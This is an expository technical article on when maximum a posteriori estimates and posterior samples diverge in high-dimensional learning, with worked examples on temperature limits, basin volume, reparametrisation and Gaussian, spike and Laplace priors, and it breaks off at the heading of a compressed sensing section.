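# MAP estimation and posterior sampling in high-dimensional learning: when the zero-temperature limit changes the solution

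## MAP estimates, posterior samples and temperature

A statistical model turns inputs into predictions using adjustable numbers called parameters, and learning means using data to set them. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each parameter setting is before seeing the data. It multiplies this distribution by how well each setting accounts for the data, then normalises the product. The result is the posterior, a new distribution over parameter settings.

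To get a single trained model from the posterior, one can take the parameter setting where the density is highest, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, or draw a setting at random. With a handful of parameters and thousands of observations, the choice hardly matters because almost all of the posterior lies in a small region around its peak. Modern models often have at least as many parameters as observations, and the two methods can then return different solutions that make different errors on new data. This happens because the probability of sampling from a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and in many dimensions differences in volume can far outweigh differences in density. Physicists describe the same trade-off in terms of energy and entropy, and statisticians have borrowed their vocabulary, especially the term "temperature".

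### Definitions

Let $\theta$ be the vector of $d$ parameters, $f_\theta(x)$ the prediction at input $x$, and $D$ the $n$ observed pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution over parameter values before observing the data. The likelihood $p(D|\theta)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if $\theta$ were the true parameter vector. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, $p(\theta|D) \propto p(D|\theta)\,p(\theta)$.

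Suppose each output equals the prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and call $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$ the inverse noise. Then minus the log of the unnormalised posterior, the energy, is

$$E(\theta) = n\beta\, L(\theta) + R(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad R(\theta) = -\log p(\theta),$$

and the posterior is $e^{-E(\theta)}$ divided by a constant. $L$ is the average misfit and $R$ the penalty from the prior. The observation count and the inverse noise both multiply the misfit, and neither touches the penalty. For a classifier, $L$ is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $\beta$ is 1. Energies come in nats, the unit of natural logarithms: a difference of one nat is a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ in probability density.

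Three learners follow from the same posterior. The MAP estimate is the $\theta$ that minimises $E$. A posterior sample is one random draw from $p(\theta|D)$, and physicists call a learner that returns such a draw a Gibbs learner. The posterior mean averages either the parameters or, more usefully, the predictions $f_\theta(x)$ over the whole posterior. When the model and prior are correct, the averaged prediction has the lowest possible expected squared error.

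Most people who train models are doing MAP estimation. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) matches squared error with Gaussian noise, absolute error with Laplace noise, and cross-entropy with a categorical likelihood. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of $|\theta|^2$ to the loss, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. A regularised loss is therefore an energy, and its global minimiser is a MAP estimate.

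The posterior also solves a minimisation problem of its own, over distributions instead of points. In the formulation that McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel (2019), in *Gibbs Posterior Convergence and the Thermodynamic Formalism*, take from earlier work, the posterior is the distribution $\mu$ with the smallest sum of expected loss and relative entropy to the prior, $\int \mu \log(\mu/p)$. The loss there need not be a log-likelihood. With some other loss in the exponent, statisticians speak of a Gibbs posterior, and the algebra is unchanged. Substituting $p = e^{-R}$ turns the sum into

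$$F(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[E] - S(\mu), \qquad S(\mu) = -\int \mu \log \mu .$$

$S$ is the entropy, which equals $\log V$ for a distribution spread evenly over a region of volume $V$. In the free energy $F$, a larger volume can compensate for a worse fit: a region whose energy is 10 nats higher holds as much posterior probability as a lower-energy one if its volume is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times larger. Minimising $E$ alone leaves out the entropy term and therefore ignores volume.

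### Temperature and its two limits

The device that connects the learners is a number $T$ that divides the energy:

$$p_T(\theta) \propto e^{-E(\theta)/T}.$$

At $T = 1$, $p_T$ is the posterior. Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, introduced $p_T$ to Bayesian statistics to restore blurred and noisy images. Their parameters were the grey levels of the pixels in the original image and the positions of edges, and their prior favoured spatial continuity. Even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has $2^{4096}$ possible settings, too many to search exhaustively for the most probable one. They instead updated one site at a time at random, according to $p_T$, and gradually lowered $T$, imitating the slow cooling that brings a metal to an orderly state. They proved that if the temperature falls to zero but stays above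 $c/\log(1+k)$ at the $k$-th update, for a large enough constant $c$, the images converge in distribution to those of lowest energy. This schedule was far too slow to use, so their restorations used much smaller values of $c$. They credited the annealing idea to Černý and to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who had applied it to combinatorial problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

Cooling the whole posterior means dividing both the misfit and the prior's penalty by $T$, which raises the product of likelihood and prior to the power $1/T$. A parameter setting whose energy is $\Delta$ above the minimum then has density $e^{-\Delta/T}$ relative to the density at the minimum. For any positive $\Delta$, this ratio goes to zero as $T$ does, leaving only the MAP estimate.

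Authors also use the phrase "zero temperature" for a different operation: sending $\beta$ to infinity in

$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto e^{-n\beta L(\theta)}\, p(\theta)$$

with the prior held fixed. This is sharpening the likelihood. Settings that fit worse than the best still lose all their weight. Among the settings that share the best fit, though, the misfit no longer discriminates, and the prior keeps the shape it had. The limit is the prior restricted to the best-fitting settings, or more exactly the prior conditioned on a misfit within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. If only one setting attains the best fit, the restricted prior is a single point. Otherwise it is a genuine distribution, however small the noise.

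Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, gave the general theory for a fixed probability $Q$ and a continuous energy $H$. He studied the probability that the zero-temperature limit induces on the set where $H$ is smallest. The sharpened likelihood is the case where $Q$ is the prior and $H$ is the misfit. If the set of minimisers is a union of smooth pieces and $H$ satisfies some smoothness conditions, the limit is concentrated on the pieces of highest dimension. For example, if a surface, a curve and an isolated point all fit the data equally well, the surface receives all the probability.

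The two limits differ even in a model with two parameters. Suppose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have independent standard Gaussian priors, and the only observation is that their sum is 1, with inverse noise $\beta$. The energy has its minimum at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = \beta/(1+2\beta)$, which is 0.476 for $\beta = 10$ and approaches 0.5 as the noise vanishes. Cooling the posterior concentrates it at that point. If we instead sharpen the likelihood without cooling, the posterior concentrates on the whole line $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$ and keeps the prior's Gaussian spread along it. In this limit $\theta_1$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so a draw such as (1.2, −0.2) is typical.

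More data and less noise also have different effects here, even though $n$ and $\beta$ enter the energy as a product. Repeating the same measurement, or making it more precise, does not change the line of perfect fits, but measuring $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ reduces the line to a point. New observations usually narrow the set of perfect fits in this way, and in the classical setting, where $d$ is fixed, they leave only one. For that setting, *The Exponential Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, by Fu and Kass, shows that under mild conditions the posterior concentrates around its mode at an exponential rate as $n$ grows. This result justifies treating a MAP estimate and a posterior sample as interchangeable. It fails if $d$ grows with $n$, or if the model contains redundant parameters that no observation can distinguish.

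### Langevin training

Neural networks have a natural counterpart of $T$. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. In continuous time it follows

$$d\theta = -\nabla E(\theta)\,ds + \sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is random noise, and its long-run distribution is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, as Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, recalls. A program that runs long enough in small enough steps therefore produces samples from the posterior at the chosen temperature.

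Which of the two limits a practitioner reaches by turning down the noise depends on a detail of the training recipe. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, write the update as

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\Big[\gamma\,\theta + \nabla\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\Big] + \sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi,$$

with learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\gamma$ and standard Gaussian noise $\xi$. For small $\eta$ the long-run distribution is

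$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2T}|\theta|^2 - \frac{1}{nT}\sum_i \big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\Big).$$

The first term is a Gaussian prior with variance $T/\gamma$. With a weight decay of 0.01, lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the prior variance from 1 to 0.01. Lowering $T$ with the weight decay fixed sharpens the prior and likelihood by the same factor, so the minimiser stays the same while the spread around it shrinks. This is cooling, and its limit is the MAP estimate. Keeping the prior variance fixed at $s^2$ requires lowering the weight decay with the temperature, as $\gamma = T/s^2$. Then only the likelihood sharpens, and the long-run distribution approaches the prior restricted to the best-fitting parameter settings. Two experiments with the same sequence of temperatures can therefore approach different limits.

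The second term involves another convention, which is that the loss is an average. The noise variance it implies for each observation is therefore $nT/2$, so doubling the data at fixed $T$ doubles the implied noise and the likelihood gets no sharper. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2025) divides the whole log posterior by the number of observations, as people who train networks normally do to keep learning rates comparable. In those units the true posterior is at $T = 1/n$, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 training examples, so interpreting a temperature requires knowing what it divides.

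At $T = 0$ the noise disappears, and Duffield and colleagues show that each sampler in their family then becomes an ordinary differential equation, a continuous-time version of gradient descent. Gradient descent is thus the noiseless limit of posterior sampling, but the solution depends on how the noise is removed. Reducing the noise to zero slowly while the sampler keeps exploring leads to the global minimum, whereas starting with no noise leads downhill to whichever local minimum lies below the starting point.

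Without noise and weight decay, training reduces to plain gradient descent on the misfit, which never changes $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ in the two-parameter example above. A run from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), the point that the MAP estimate approaches. A run that starts from a random draw from the prior ends at a random draw from the restricted prior, which is equivalent to sampling the sharpened posterior. This equivalence depends on the model being linear and is not guaranteed for neural networks.

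### Two basins in a thousand dimensions

The posteriors discussed so far have one peak or one connected set of best fits. The more important case is a posterior with two separate regions, one that fits slightly better and one that is larger.

Let the prior be flat over a region that contains both, let $d = 1{,}000$, and measure misfit in nats. Near the bottom of the narrow basin the average misfit is

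$$L(\theta) = L_0 + \tfrac{h}{2}|\theta - a|^2,$$

and near the bottom of the wide one it is

$$L(\theta) = L_0 + 0.01 + \tfrac{h}{8}|\theta - b|^2 .$$

The narrow basin fits better by 0.01 nats per observation. The wide basin has a quarter of the curvature, so the posterior in it has twice the standard deviation in every direction: $2/\sqrt{nh}$ against $1/\sqrt{nh}$. Both widths shrink as data accumulate, and their ratio stays at two. Integrating the two Gaussian bumps gives the odds

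$$\frac{P(\text{wide})}{P(\text{narrow})} = 2^{1000}\, e^{-0.01\,n}, \qquad \log \text{odds} = 693.1 - 0.01\,n .$$

| Observations $n$ | Narrow basin's advantage in fit (nats) | Wide basin's advantage in volume (nats) | Posterior probability of the wide basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 693 | practically 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 693 | practically 1 |
| 69,000 | 690 | 693 | 96% |
| 69,315 | 693 | 693 | 50% |
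| 70,000 | 700 | 693 | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 693 | practically 0 |

A posterior sample lands in the wide basin until $n$ reaches about 69,300, and in the narrow one afterwards. The switch takes place over about a thousand observations, little more than one per cent of that number. The MAP estimate is at the bottom of the narrow basin for every $n \ge 1$, because the density there is higher by the factor $e^{0.01n}$ and the maximisation has no term for basin width.

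In this example, 10,000 observations for 1,000 parameters is about a seventh of the data required for the two learners to agree, though it would ordinarily count as a lot. "Large $n$" has to mean large relative to the entropy difference between the competing regions. If that difference comes from a modest ratio of widths in each direction, it grows in proportion to $d$. The crossover would come at 693 observations with 10 parameters and at 69 million with a million parameters, which is about 69 observations per parameter in both cases. An argument that holds $d$ constant while $n$ goes to infinity therefore does not apply to a model whose size grows with its data set.

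Samples consistently fall in the wide basin, despite its worse fit, because the sampler hardly ever visits the bottom of either basin. Each of the 1,000 directions contributes half a nat of energy on average, so a typical draw lies about 500 nats above the minimum of its own basin. At $n = 1{,}000$ that is half a nat per observation, fifty times the difference in depth between the basins. Where the samples fall therefore depends on the volume at that height, and the wide basin has vastly more of it.

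Cooling moves the crossover. At temperature $T$ the log odds become $693.1 - 0.01\,n/T$, since the basin widths grow or shrink together and only the misfit term feels the division. With 10,000 observations the wide basin dominates at $T = 1$ and goes on dominating down to $T \approx 0.144$. Below that the narrow basin takes over. If $d$ and $n$ grow together at ten observations per parameter, the critical temperature stays at 0.144 and the switch becomes a jump, so that no amount of local refinement of a sample drawn at $T = 1$ would lead to the MAP estimate. This is the precise sense in which the zero-temperature limit can change the solution. (Practitioners do run image classifiers at temperatures below 1, the "cold posteriors" of a later section.)

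Sharpening the likelihood also leads to the narrow basin, because the likelihood has a unique maximum there. The two zero-temperature limits therefore agree in this example, but they differ from the posterior. A non-flat prior changes the numbers but not the overall pattern. If the prior log density were 50 nats higher at the bottom of the wide basin than at the bottom of the narrow one, the MAP estimate would start in the wide basin and move to the narrow one after 5,000 observations, while a posterior sample would move after about 74,300. This example does not show which learner predicts better. The narrow basin's advantage of 0.01 nats per observation may reflect a real feature of the data source, or it may come from fitting noise in the training set.

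### When several minima tie

If the two basins fitted equally well, the MAP estimate would not be unique, and one might expect the cooled posterior to choose between them evenly. It does not, in general. Suppose the energy has finitely many minimisers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ of equal depth, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian at the $i$-th, the matrix of second derivatives that measures its curvature. As Bras reports from Hwang's work, the limit as $T \to 0$ is a set of point masses with weights

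$$w_i \propto \det(H_i)^{-1/2},$$

provided that every Hessian is positive definite. The volume of each basin at low temperature is proportional to $T^{d/2}\det(H_i)^{-1/2}$. The power of $T$ is common to all of them and cancels, and the determinant remains. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025), on a method for training energy-based systems at finite temperature, derives the same weights and points out that they are uniform only if all the determinants agree. For the two basins of the last example, with the difference in fit removed, the odds in favour of the wide one would be $2^{1000}$ to 1 all the way down to zero temperature.

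Geman and Geman's theorem gives a uniform distribution over the tied minima. The two results are compatible because the pixels in their model take discrete values, so each tied image is a single state with no neighbourhood whose volume could differ from another's.

Flatter minima have a still larger advantage when some second derivatives vanish. For example, an energy with one parameter might have two minima of equal depth, rising like $x^2$ near the first and like $x^4$ near the second. At temperature $T$, samples near the first lie about $T^{1/2}$ from it, and samples near the second about $T^{1/4}$. The probability of being near the quadratic minimum therefore falls like $T^{1/4}$, to about one per cent at $T = 10^{-8}$ and to zero in the limit. Bras treats the general case, building on a theorem by Athreya and Hwang. Each direction at each minimum has an exponent, 1/2 for quadratic growth,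 1/4 for quartic and so on, and only the minima with the smallest sum of exponents keep any probability in the limit.

In the zero-temperature limit of a cooled posterior, entropy only breaks ties between equally high posterior maxima. It matters more when only the likelihood is sharpened, because all perfect fits have the same misfit, and a model with more parameters than observations can have a continuum of them. The prior and the volume around each part of that continuum then determine how probability is distributed over it.

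### MAP depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of parameter, so its value depends on the scale used for the parameter. Bob Carpenter gives an example for the statistical software Stan in *The Impact of Reparameterization on Point Estimates* (2016). A trial with unknown success probability $\theta$ succeeds 4 times out of 10, and the prior on $\theta$ is flat. The posterior density is proportional to $\theta^4(1-\theta)^6$, which peaks at $\theta = 0.40$.

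Now describe the same unknown by its log odds, $\alpha = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. To keep the probability of every interval the same, the density has to pick up the factor

$$\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}\right| = \theta(1-\theta),$$

the Jacobian of the change. The density of $\alpha$ is therefore proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)^7$. Its peak lies at $\alpha = -0.336$, which converts back to $\theta = 5/12$, or 0.417. Same prior, same data, and a different MAP estimate. Carpenter also sampled the posterior in both coordinates. After conversion back to $\theta$, the draws had the same mean of 0.42 and the same tenth, fiftieth and ninetieth percentiles: 0.24, 0.41 and 0.60.

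The shift can be much bigger than 0.017. In *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, Cerquides (2021) plots the Beta(½, ½) distribution, a common prior for a coin's bias $\theta$. Its density has peaks at both 0 and 1. In the coordinate $\arcsin\theta$ it has a single peak at $\theta = 0$, and in $1/\theta$ it has a single peak at $\theta = 1$.

*Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) notes that posterior means also lack invariance. This is compatible with Carpenter's result because invariance depends on what is being averaged. The mean of $\theta$ is 0.417 whichever coordinate the sampler works in, but the mean of $\alpha$ is −0.367, which converts back to 0.409. Averaging a fixed quantity, such as a prediction, therefore gives the same answer in any coordinates, while an estimate made by averaging the coordinates themselves depends on which ones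 are used.

The dependence comes from the loss function behind MAP. As *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) notes, MAP is strictly speaking a limit of Bayes estimators under 0–1 loss. The loss is 1 for any estimate farther than $\epsilon$ from the truth and 0 otherwise. The best estimate is the centre of the ball of radius $\epsilon$ that holds the most probability, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks, that centre moves to the peak of the density. A ball in $\theta$ is not a ball in $\alpha$, so the two parameterisations can give different estimates.

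In high dimension the Jacobian is a product over all the directions, so its effect grows with $d$, as entropy does. In the two-basin example, changing to coordinates that leave the narrow basin unchanged and halve all lengths inside the wide one raises the density in the wide basin by a factor of $2^{1000}$. The MAP estimate then lies in the wide basin until $n$ reaches about 69,300, as the posterior sample does. The earlier finding that MAP stays in the narrow basin at every $n$ depended on using the coordinates in which the prior was flat. Qiu and colleagues make the strong general claim that re-parametrising a model can make any parameter setting the maximum of the posterior. A later section gives a matrix example in which two standard ways of writing the same model lead to different penalties.

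One response is to measure volume in a way that does not depend on coordinates. Cerquides uses the Fisher metric, which measures the distance between parameter settings by how easily they could be told apart using data, and defines an invariant MAP estimate as the peak of the density relative to Fisher volume. For Carpenter's trial this gives $4.5/11$, or 0.409. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the same point about neural networks. The usual change-of-density formula ignores the metric, and including it keeps the modes in place under reparametrization.

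Qiu and colleagues tried the related idea of looking for the most probable function in place of the most probable parameters. Their objective adds a term to the log posterior,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_\theta(x)^\top J_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $J_\theta(x)$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameters. For a model that fits well under squared error, with the expectation over the training inputs, the matrix inside is approximately the Hessian of the loss. The added term is then the logarithm of $\det(H)^{-1/2}$, the very factor that weights tied minima by volume, so the method puts back much of the entropy that ordinary MAP omits. On a regression problem with a known answer it found flatter minima and generalised better. On neural networks the exact objective admits trivial solutions of infinite density, because the determinant can be zero. A workable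 approximation improved calibration, meaning the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but ordinary MAP was often just as accurate. The method also requires a choice of the inputs $x$ on which to compare functions, so it replaces the arbitrariness of coordinates with a decision that the user at least makes openly.

The two zero-temperature limits also differ in whether they depend on the choice of coordinates. Cooling raises the whole density to the power $1/T$, including any Jacobian factor from the coordinates, so for any $T$ other than 1 the cooled distribution depends on the parametrisation. Sharpening the likelihood multiplies the prior, a fixed probability distribution, by a function of the fit. Reparametrising the model changes neither of these, so the sharpened posterior and its limit are the same in every parametrisation.

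## Linear measurements: how the prior decides which estimator wins

The two-basin example left open which learner predicts better. For linear measurements with Gaussian noise, we can calculate the answer, which depends on the prior. Under a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate always has a smaller expected squared error than a random draw from the posterior. Adding a narrow spike with a thousandth of the probability to that prior can make MAP several times worse than the random draw.

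### A Gaussian prior

Let the data be $y = A\theta^* + \varepsilon$, where $\theta^*$ is the true vector of $d$ unknowns, $A$ a known matrix with $n$ rows, and $\varepsilon$ Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With a standard Gaussian prior on each unknown, the energy is

$$E(\theta) = \frac{|y - A\theta|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{|\theta|^2}{2}.$$

A sum of two quadratics is quadratic, so the posterior is Gaussian too. Specialised to this prior, the formulas in *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) give its covariance and mean as

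$$\Sigma = \Big(I + \frac{A^\top A}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\Sigma A^\top y}{\sigma^2}.$$

A Gaussian density peaks at its mean, so the MAP estimate is the posterior mean $\mu$. Ridge regression computes this estimate by least squares with a penalty on squared length.

Now draw a posterior sample $\tilde\theta$. Once the data are fixed, its deviation from $\mu$ comes from the random number generator alone and is independent of the truth. The cross term in the squared error averages to zero, which leaves

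$$\mathbb{E}\,|\tilde\theta - \theta^*|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\mu - \theta^*|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,|\tilde\theta - \mu|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma .$$

The first term is the expected squared error of the MAP estimate, and the second is the spread of the sampler. When the prior is correct, the two terms are equal because the truth and the sample have the same distribution given the data. A single sample therefore has twice the expected squared error of the MAP estimate. If the prior is wrong, the first term changes but the second still adds to it, so a sample from a Gaussian posterior never has a lower expected squared error than the posterior's peak.

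Suppose there are 1,000 unknown coordinates with prior variance 1, and nine readings of each with noise variance 1. Inverse variances add, so the posterior variance is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$ per coordinate, and the MAP estimate is 0.9 times the average reading. Its expected total squared error is 100, compared with 200 for a single posterior sample. Averaging several samples removes most of the extra error. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) derives an error of $(P+1)/P$ times the minimum for an average of $P$ samples, so averaging ten samples here gives an error of 110.

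More data shrink both errors but don't change their ratio. With $k$ readings per coordinate, the error is $1000/(k+1)$ for MAP and $2000/(k+1)$ for a posterior sample, or 1 and 2 after 999 readings. The two estimates converge on each other only as fast as they converge on the truth. If the number of coordinates grows with the data, so that each still has nine readings, the gap stays at 0.1 per coordinate. This gap matters less for predicting a new reading than for estimating the coordinates themselves. A new reading has noise variance 1, so with nine readings per coordinate MAP predicts it with squared error 1.1 and a sample with 1.2, which is only nine per cent more.

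### The shell around the peak

The squared distance from a sample to the MAP estimate is 0.1 times a sum of 1,000 squared standard Gaussians. It has mean 100 and standard deviation 4.5, so the samples concentrate in a thin shell at radius 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Their energy is about 500 nats above the minimum, as in each basin of the earlier example. Fewer than one sample in $10^{138}$ falls within distance 5 of the MAP estimate.

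As with the two basins, volume outweighs density here, but beyond the shell the density falls faster than the volume grows. The product of the two is concentrated in a region called the typical set, and *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) argues that only this region contributes appreciably to any posterior average. The effect also appears in far fewer than a thousand dimensions. An appendix to *Investigating the Hard State of MAXI J1820+070* (2024) works it out for a 24-dimensional Gaussian, where a typical draw lies about 4.8 standard deviations from the mode and has a log density about 11.5 nats lower than at the mode.

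The truth lies on the same shell, about 10 from the MAP estimate. It is about 14.1 (the square root of 200) from a posterior sample, because two random directions in a thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The MAP estimate is therefore closer to the truth than a sample is, even though it is quite unlike any plausible truth.

Image restoration involves a tradeoff between low squared error and outputs that look like real images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) defines perfect perceptual quality as producing outputs with the same distribution as real images, and shows that sampling from the posterior achieves it with at most twice the smallest possible squared error. The factor of two relative to the posterior mean holds for any correct prior, as the section on signals hidden in noise explains. MAP can replace the posterior mean in this comparison only in the Gaussian case.

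### More unknowns than measurements

Suppose now that $n < d$, that the rows of $A$ are independent, and that the noise vanishes. The MAP estimate tends to

$$\theta_{\min} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y,$$

the shortest vector that reproduces the data exactly. For the limit of a posterior sample it helps to have a recipe for drawing one. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes a sample as a draw from the prior plus a correction from the data. In the present notation,

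$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + A^\top (AA^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,(y + \tilde\varepsilon - A\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the prior draw and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This is a ridge regression whose penalty pulls towards $\theta_0$ instead of zero, fitted to slightly perturbed data. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) calls the method "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to Papandreou and Yuille. Setting $\theta_0$ and $\tilde\varepsilon$ to zero gives the MAP estimate.

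As $\sigma$ goes to zero the recipe becomes

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\min} + (I - \Pi)\,\theta_0, \qquad \Pi = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A,$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the $n$ directions that the measurements constrain. In the other $d-n$ directions the sample keeps whatever the prior draw happened to contain. This leftover has expected squared length $d-n$ however small the noise, so the two estimates never merge. The minimum-norm fit is what cooling the posterior produces, and the minimum-norm fit plus leftover is what sharpening the likelihood produces, as on the line of perfect fits in the two-parameter example.

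With 1,000 unknowns and 250 noiseless measurements, the minimum-norm fit gets the 250 constrained directions right and sets the other 750 to zero, so its expected squared error is 750. A posterior sample also fits the measurements exactly, but it puts independent random numbers in the other 750 directions, which raises the expected error to 1,500. The zero vector ignores the data and has an expected error of 1,000, so it is a better estimate than the posterior sample whenever $n$ is less than half of $d$. However, the sample has a squared length of about 1,000, like the truth, while the minimum-norm fit has only about 250.

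A similar calculation works without a prior. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) adds a random vector of length $r$ to the minimum-norm fit, keeping only the part that doesn't change the fit to the data. The squared displacement averages $(1 - n/d)\,r^2$, and the expected test error grows with it. For $r^2 = 1{,}000$ and $n/d = 1/4$, this average is 750, which equals the posterior sample's extra error above.

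The minimum-norm fit performs best because it sets the unconstrained directions to zero, which is their prior mean, and the data carry no further information about them. This holds for the Gaussian prior but may not hold for others.

### A prior with a narrow spike

Let there be 100 unknowns and a prior with two components, both centred on zero:

$$p(\theta) = 0.001\;\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.01^2 I) + 0.999\;\mathcal{N}(0,\,I).$$

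Each coordinate gets one reading with noise variance $v$. Of every 1,000 signals, 999 come from the broad component, and the readings for a typical one of these have squared length $|y|^2 \approx 100(1+v)$.

The posterior has one peak for each component. Within a component of variance $s^2$, the smallest value of $|\theta|^2/2s^2 + |y-\theta|^2/2v$ is $|y|^2/2(s^2+v)$. The prior also contributes the log of the component's weight and of its normalising constant, $s^{-100}$ up to a common factor. The log density at the narrow peak minus the log density at the broad one is therefore

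$$\log\tfrac{1}{999} + 100\log 100 - \frac{|y|^2}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{v+10^{-4}} - \frac{1}{v+1}\Big) \;\approx\; -6.9 + 460.5 - \frac{50}{v}.$$

At $v = 1$ this favours the narrow peak by 404 nats, so the MAP estimate is practically zero. The sign changes at $v \approx 0.11$, where $50/v = 453.6$.

For the posterior probability of each component one has to integrate over $\theta$ instead of maximising. Under a component of variance $s^2$ every reading is Gaussian with variance $s^2+v$, and the log odds of narrow against broad are

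$$-6.9 + 50\log\frac{1+v}{v+10^{-4}} - \frac{50}{v}.$$

At $v = 1$ the terms are $-6.9 + 34.7 - 50.0 = -22.2$, so the narrow component has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The weight and the fit enter both formulas in the same way. The formulas disagree only because the narrow component gains 460.5 nats from being narrow, and most of that gain disappears on integration, since a peak that is a hundred times higher in each direction is also a hundred times narrower.

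| Noise variance $v$ | Lead of the narrow peak in log density (nats) | Posterior probability of the narrow component | Error of MAP | Error of a posterior sample | Error of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 429 | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 133 | 67 |
| 1 | 404 | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 354 | $3\times10^{-23}$ | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 204 | $2\times10^{-73}$ | 100 | 33 | 17 |
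| 0.1 | −46 | $10^{-168}$ | 9 | 18 | 9 |

While MAP stays at the narrow peak, it returns roughly zero, so its error is the signal's full squared length. A sample comes from the broad component and has error $200v/(1+v)$, twice that of the posterior mean. The sample therefore has lower error than MAP for noise variances between 0.11 and 1, by a factor of nearly five at the lower end. With more noise, the sample's own spread makes its error larger than MAP's. With less noise, MAP moves to the broad component and its error is again half the sample's. The posterior mean is at least as good as either throughout, up to rounding. Sampling helps because it accounts for volume, but the posterior mean does so too, without the extra error from the randomness of a single draw.

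Making the spike rarer hardly protects MAP, since reducing its weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only moves the threshold from 0.110 to 0.112. Adding dimensions makes the problem worse. At $v = 1$, each additional coordinate adds about 4.1 nats to the narrow peak's lead in log density and subtracts about 0.15 nats from its log odds, so the posterior's maximum and its bulk favour opposite answers more and more strongly.

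Trained image models have something like this spike. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the highest-density images under diffusion models, networks that generate images by removing noise in steps. It found blurry images and cartoons with higher densities than regular samples, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Images that compress to smaller files also tended to have higher densities. Using such a model as the prior pulls a MAP estimate towards images that the model would almost never generate.

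### The Laplace prior, where only the peak is any good

MAP estimation can also succeed where the full posterior fails. A Laplace prior has density proportional to $e^{-\lambda|\theta_i|}$ in each coordinate, and its MAP estimate is the LASSO, a standard regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The LASSO recovers sparse vectors well, but *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the full posterior under the same prior "a useless object" and proves that it does not recover them well.

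*Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) gives the rates for one reading per coordinate with unit noise. If the truth is the zero vector, the posterior's squared distance from it is at least of order $d/\lambda^2$, for $\lambda$ from 1 to well below $\sqrt d$. The best achievable rate is $\log d$. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log d} \approx 4.3$. Pure noise seldom exceeds this level in any of the 10,000 readings, so the LASSO, which sets every reading below $\lambda$ to zero, usually makes no error. The lower bound for the posterior is of order 540, compared with 9 for the optimal rate.

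This happens because the Laplace prior describes sparse signals poorly. At this $\lambda$ it gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.33 and assigns no probability to exact zeros. A sample therefore has a small error in each of the 10,000 coordinates, and the errors add up. Raising $\lambda$ to about $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, which is 33 here, would remove these errors, but the posterior could then no longer recover the nonzero coefficients at the optimal rate. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regerssion* (2023) describes this as a tuning conflict. MAP succeeds here because it uses the prior only as a penalty, and the penalty's kink at zero lets it set coefficients exactly to zero. This reason to prefer MAP would not apply to signals drawn from the Laplace prior itself.

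### Compressed sensing by posterior sampling

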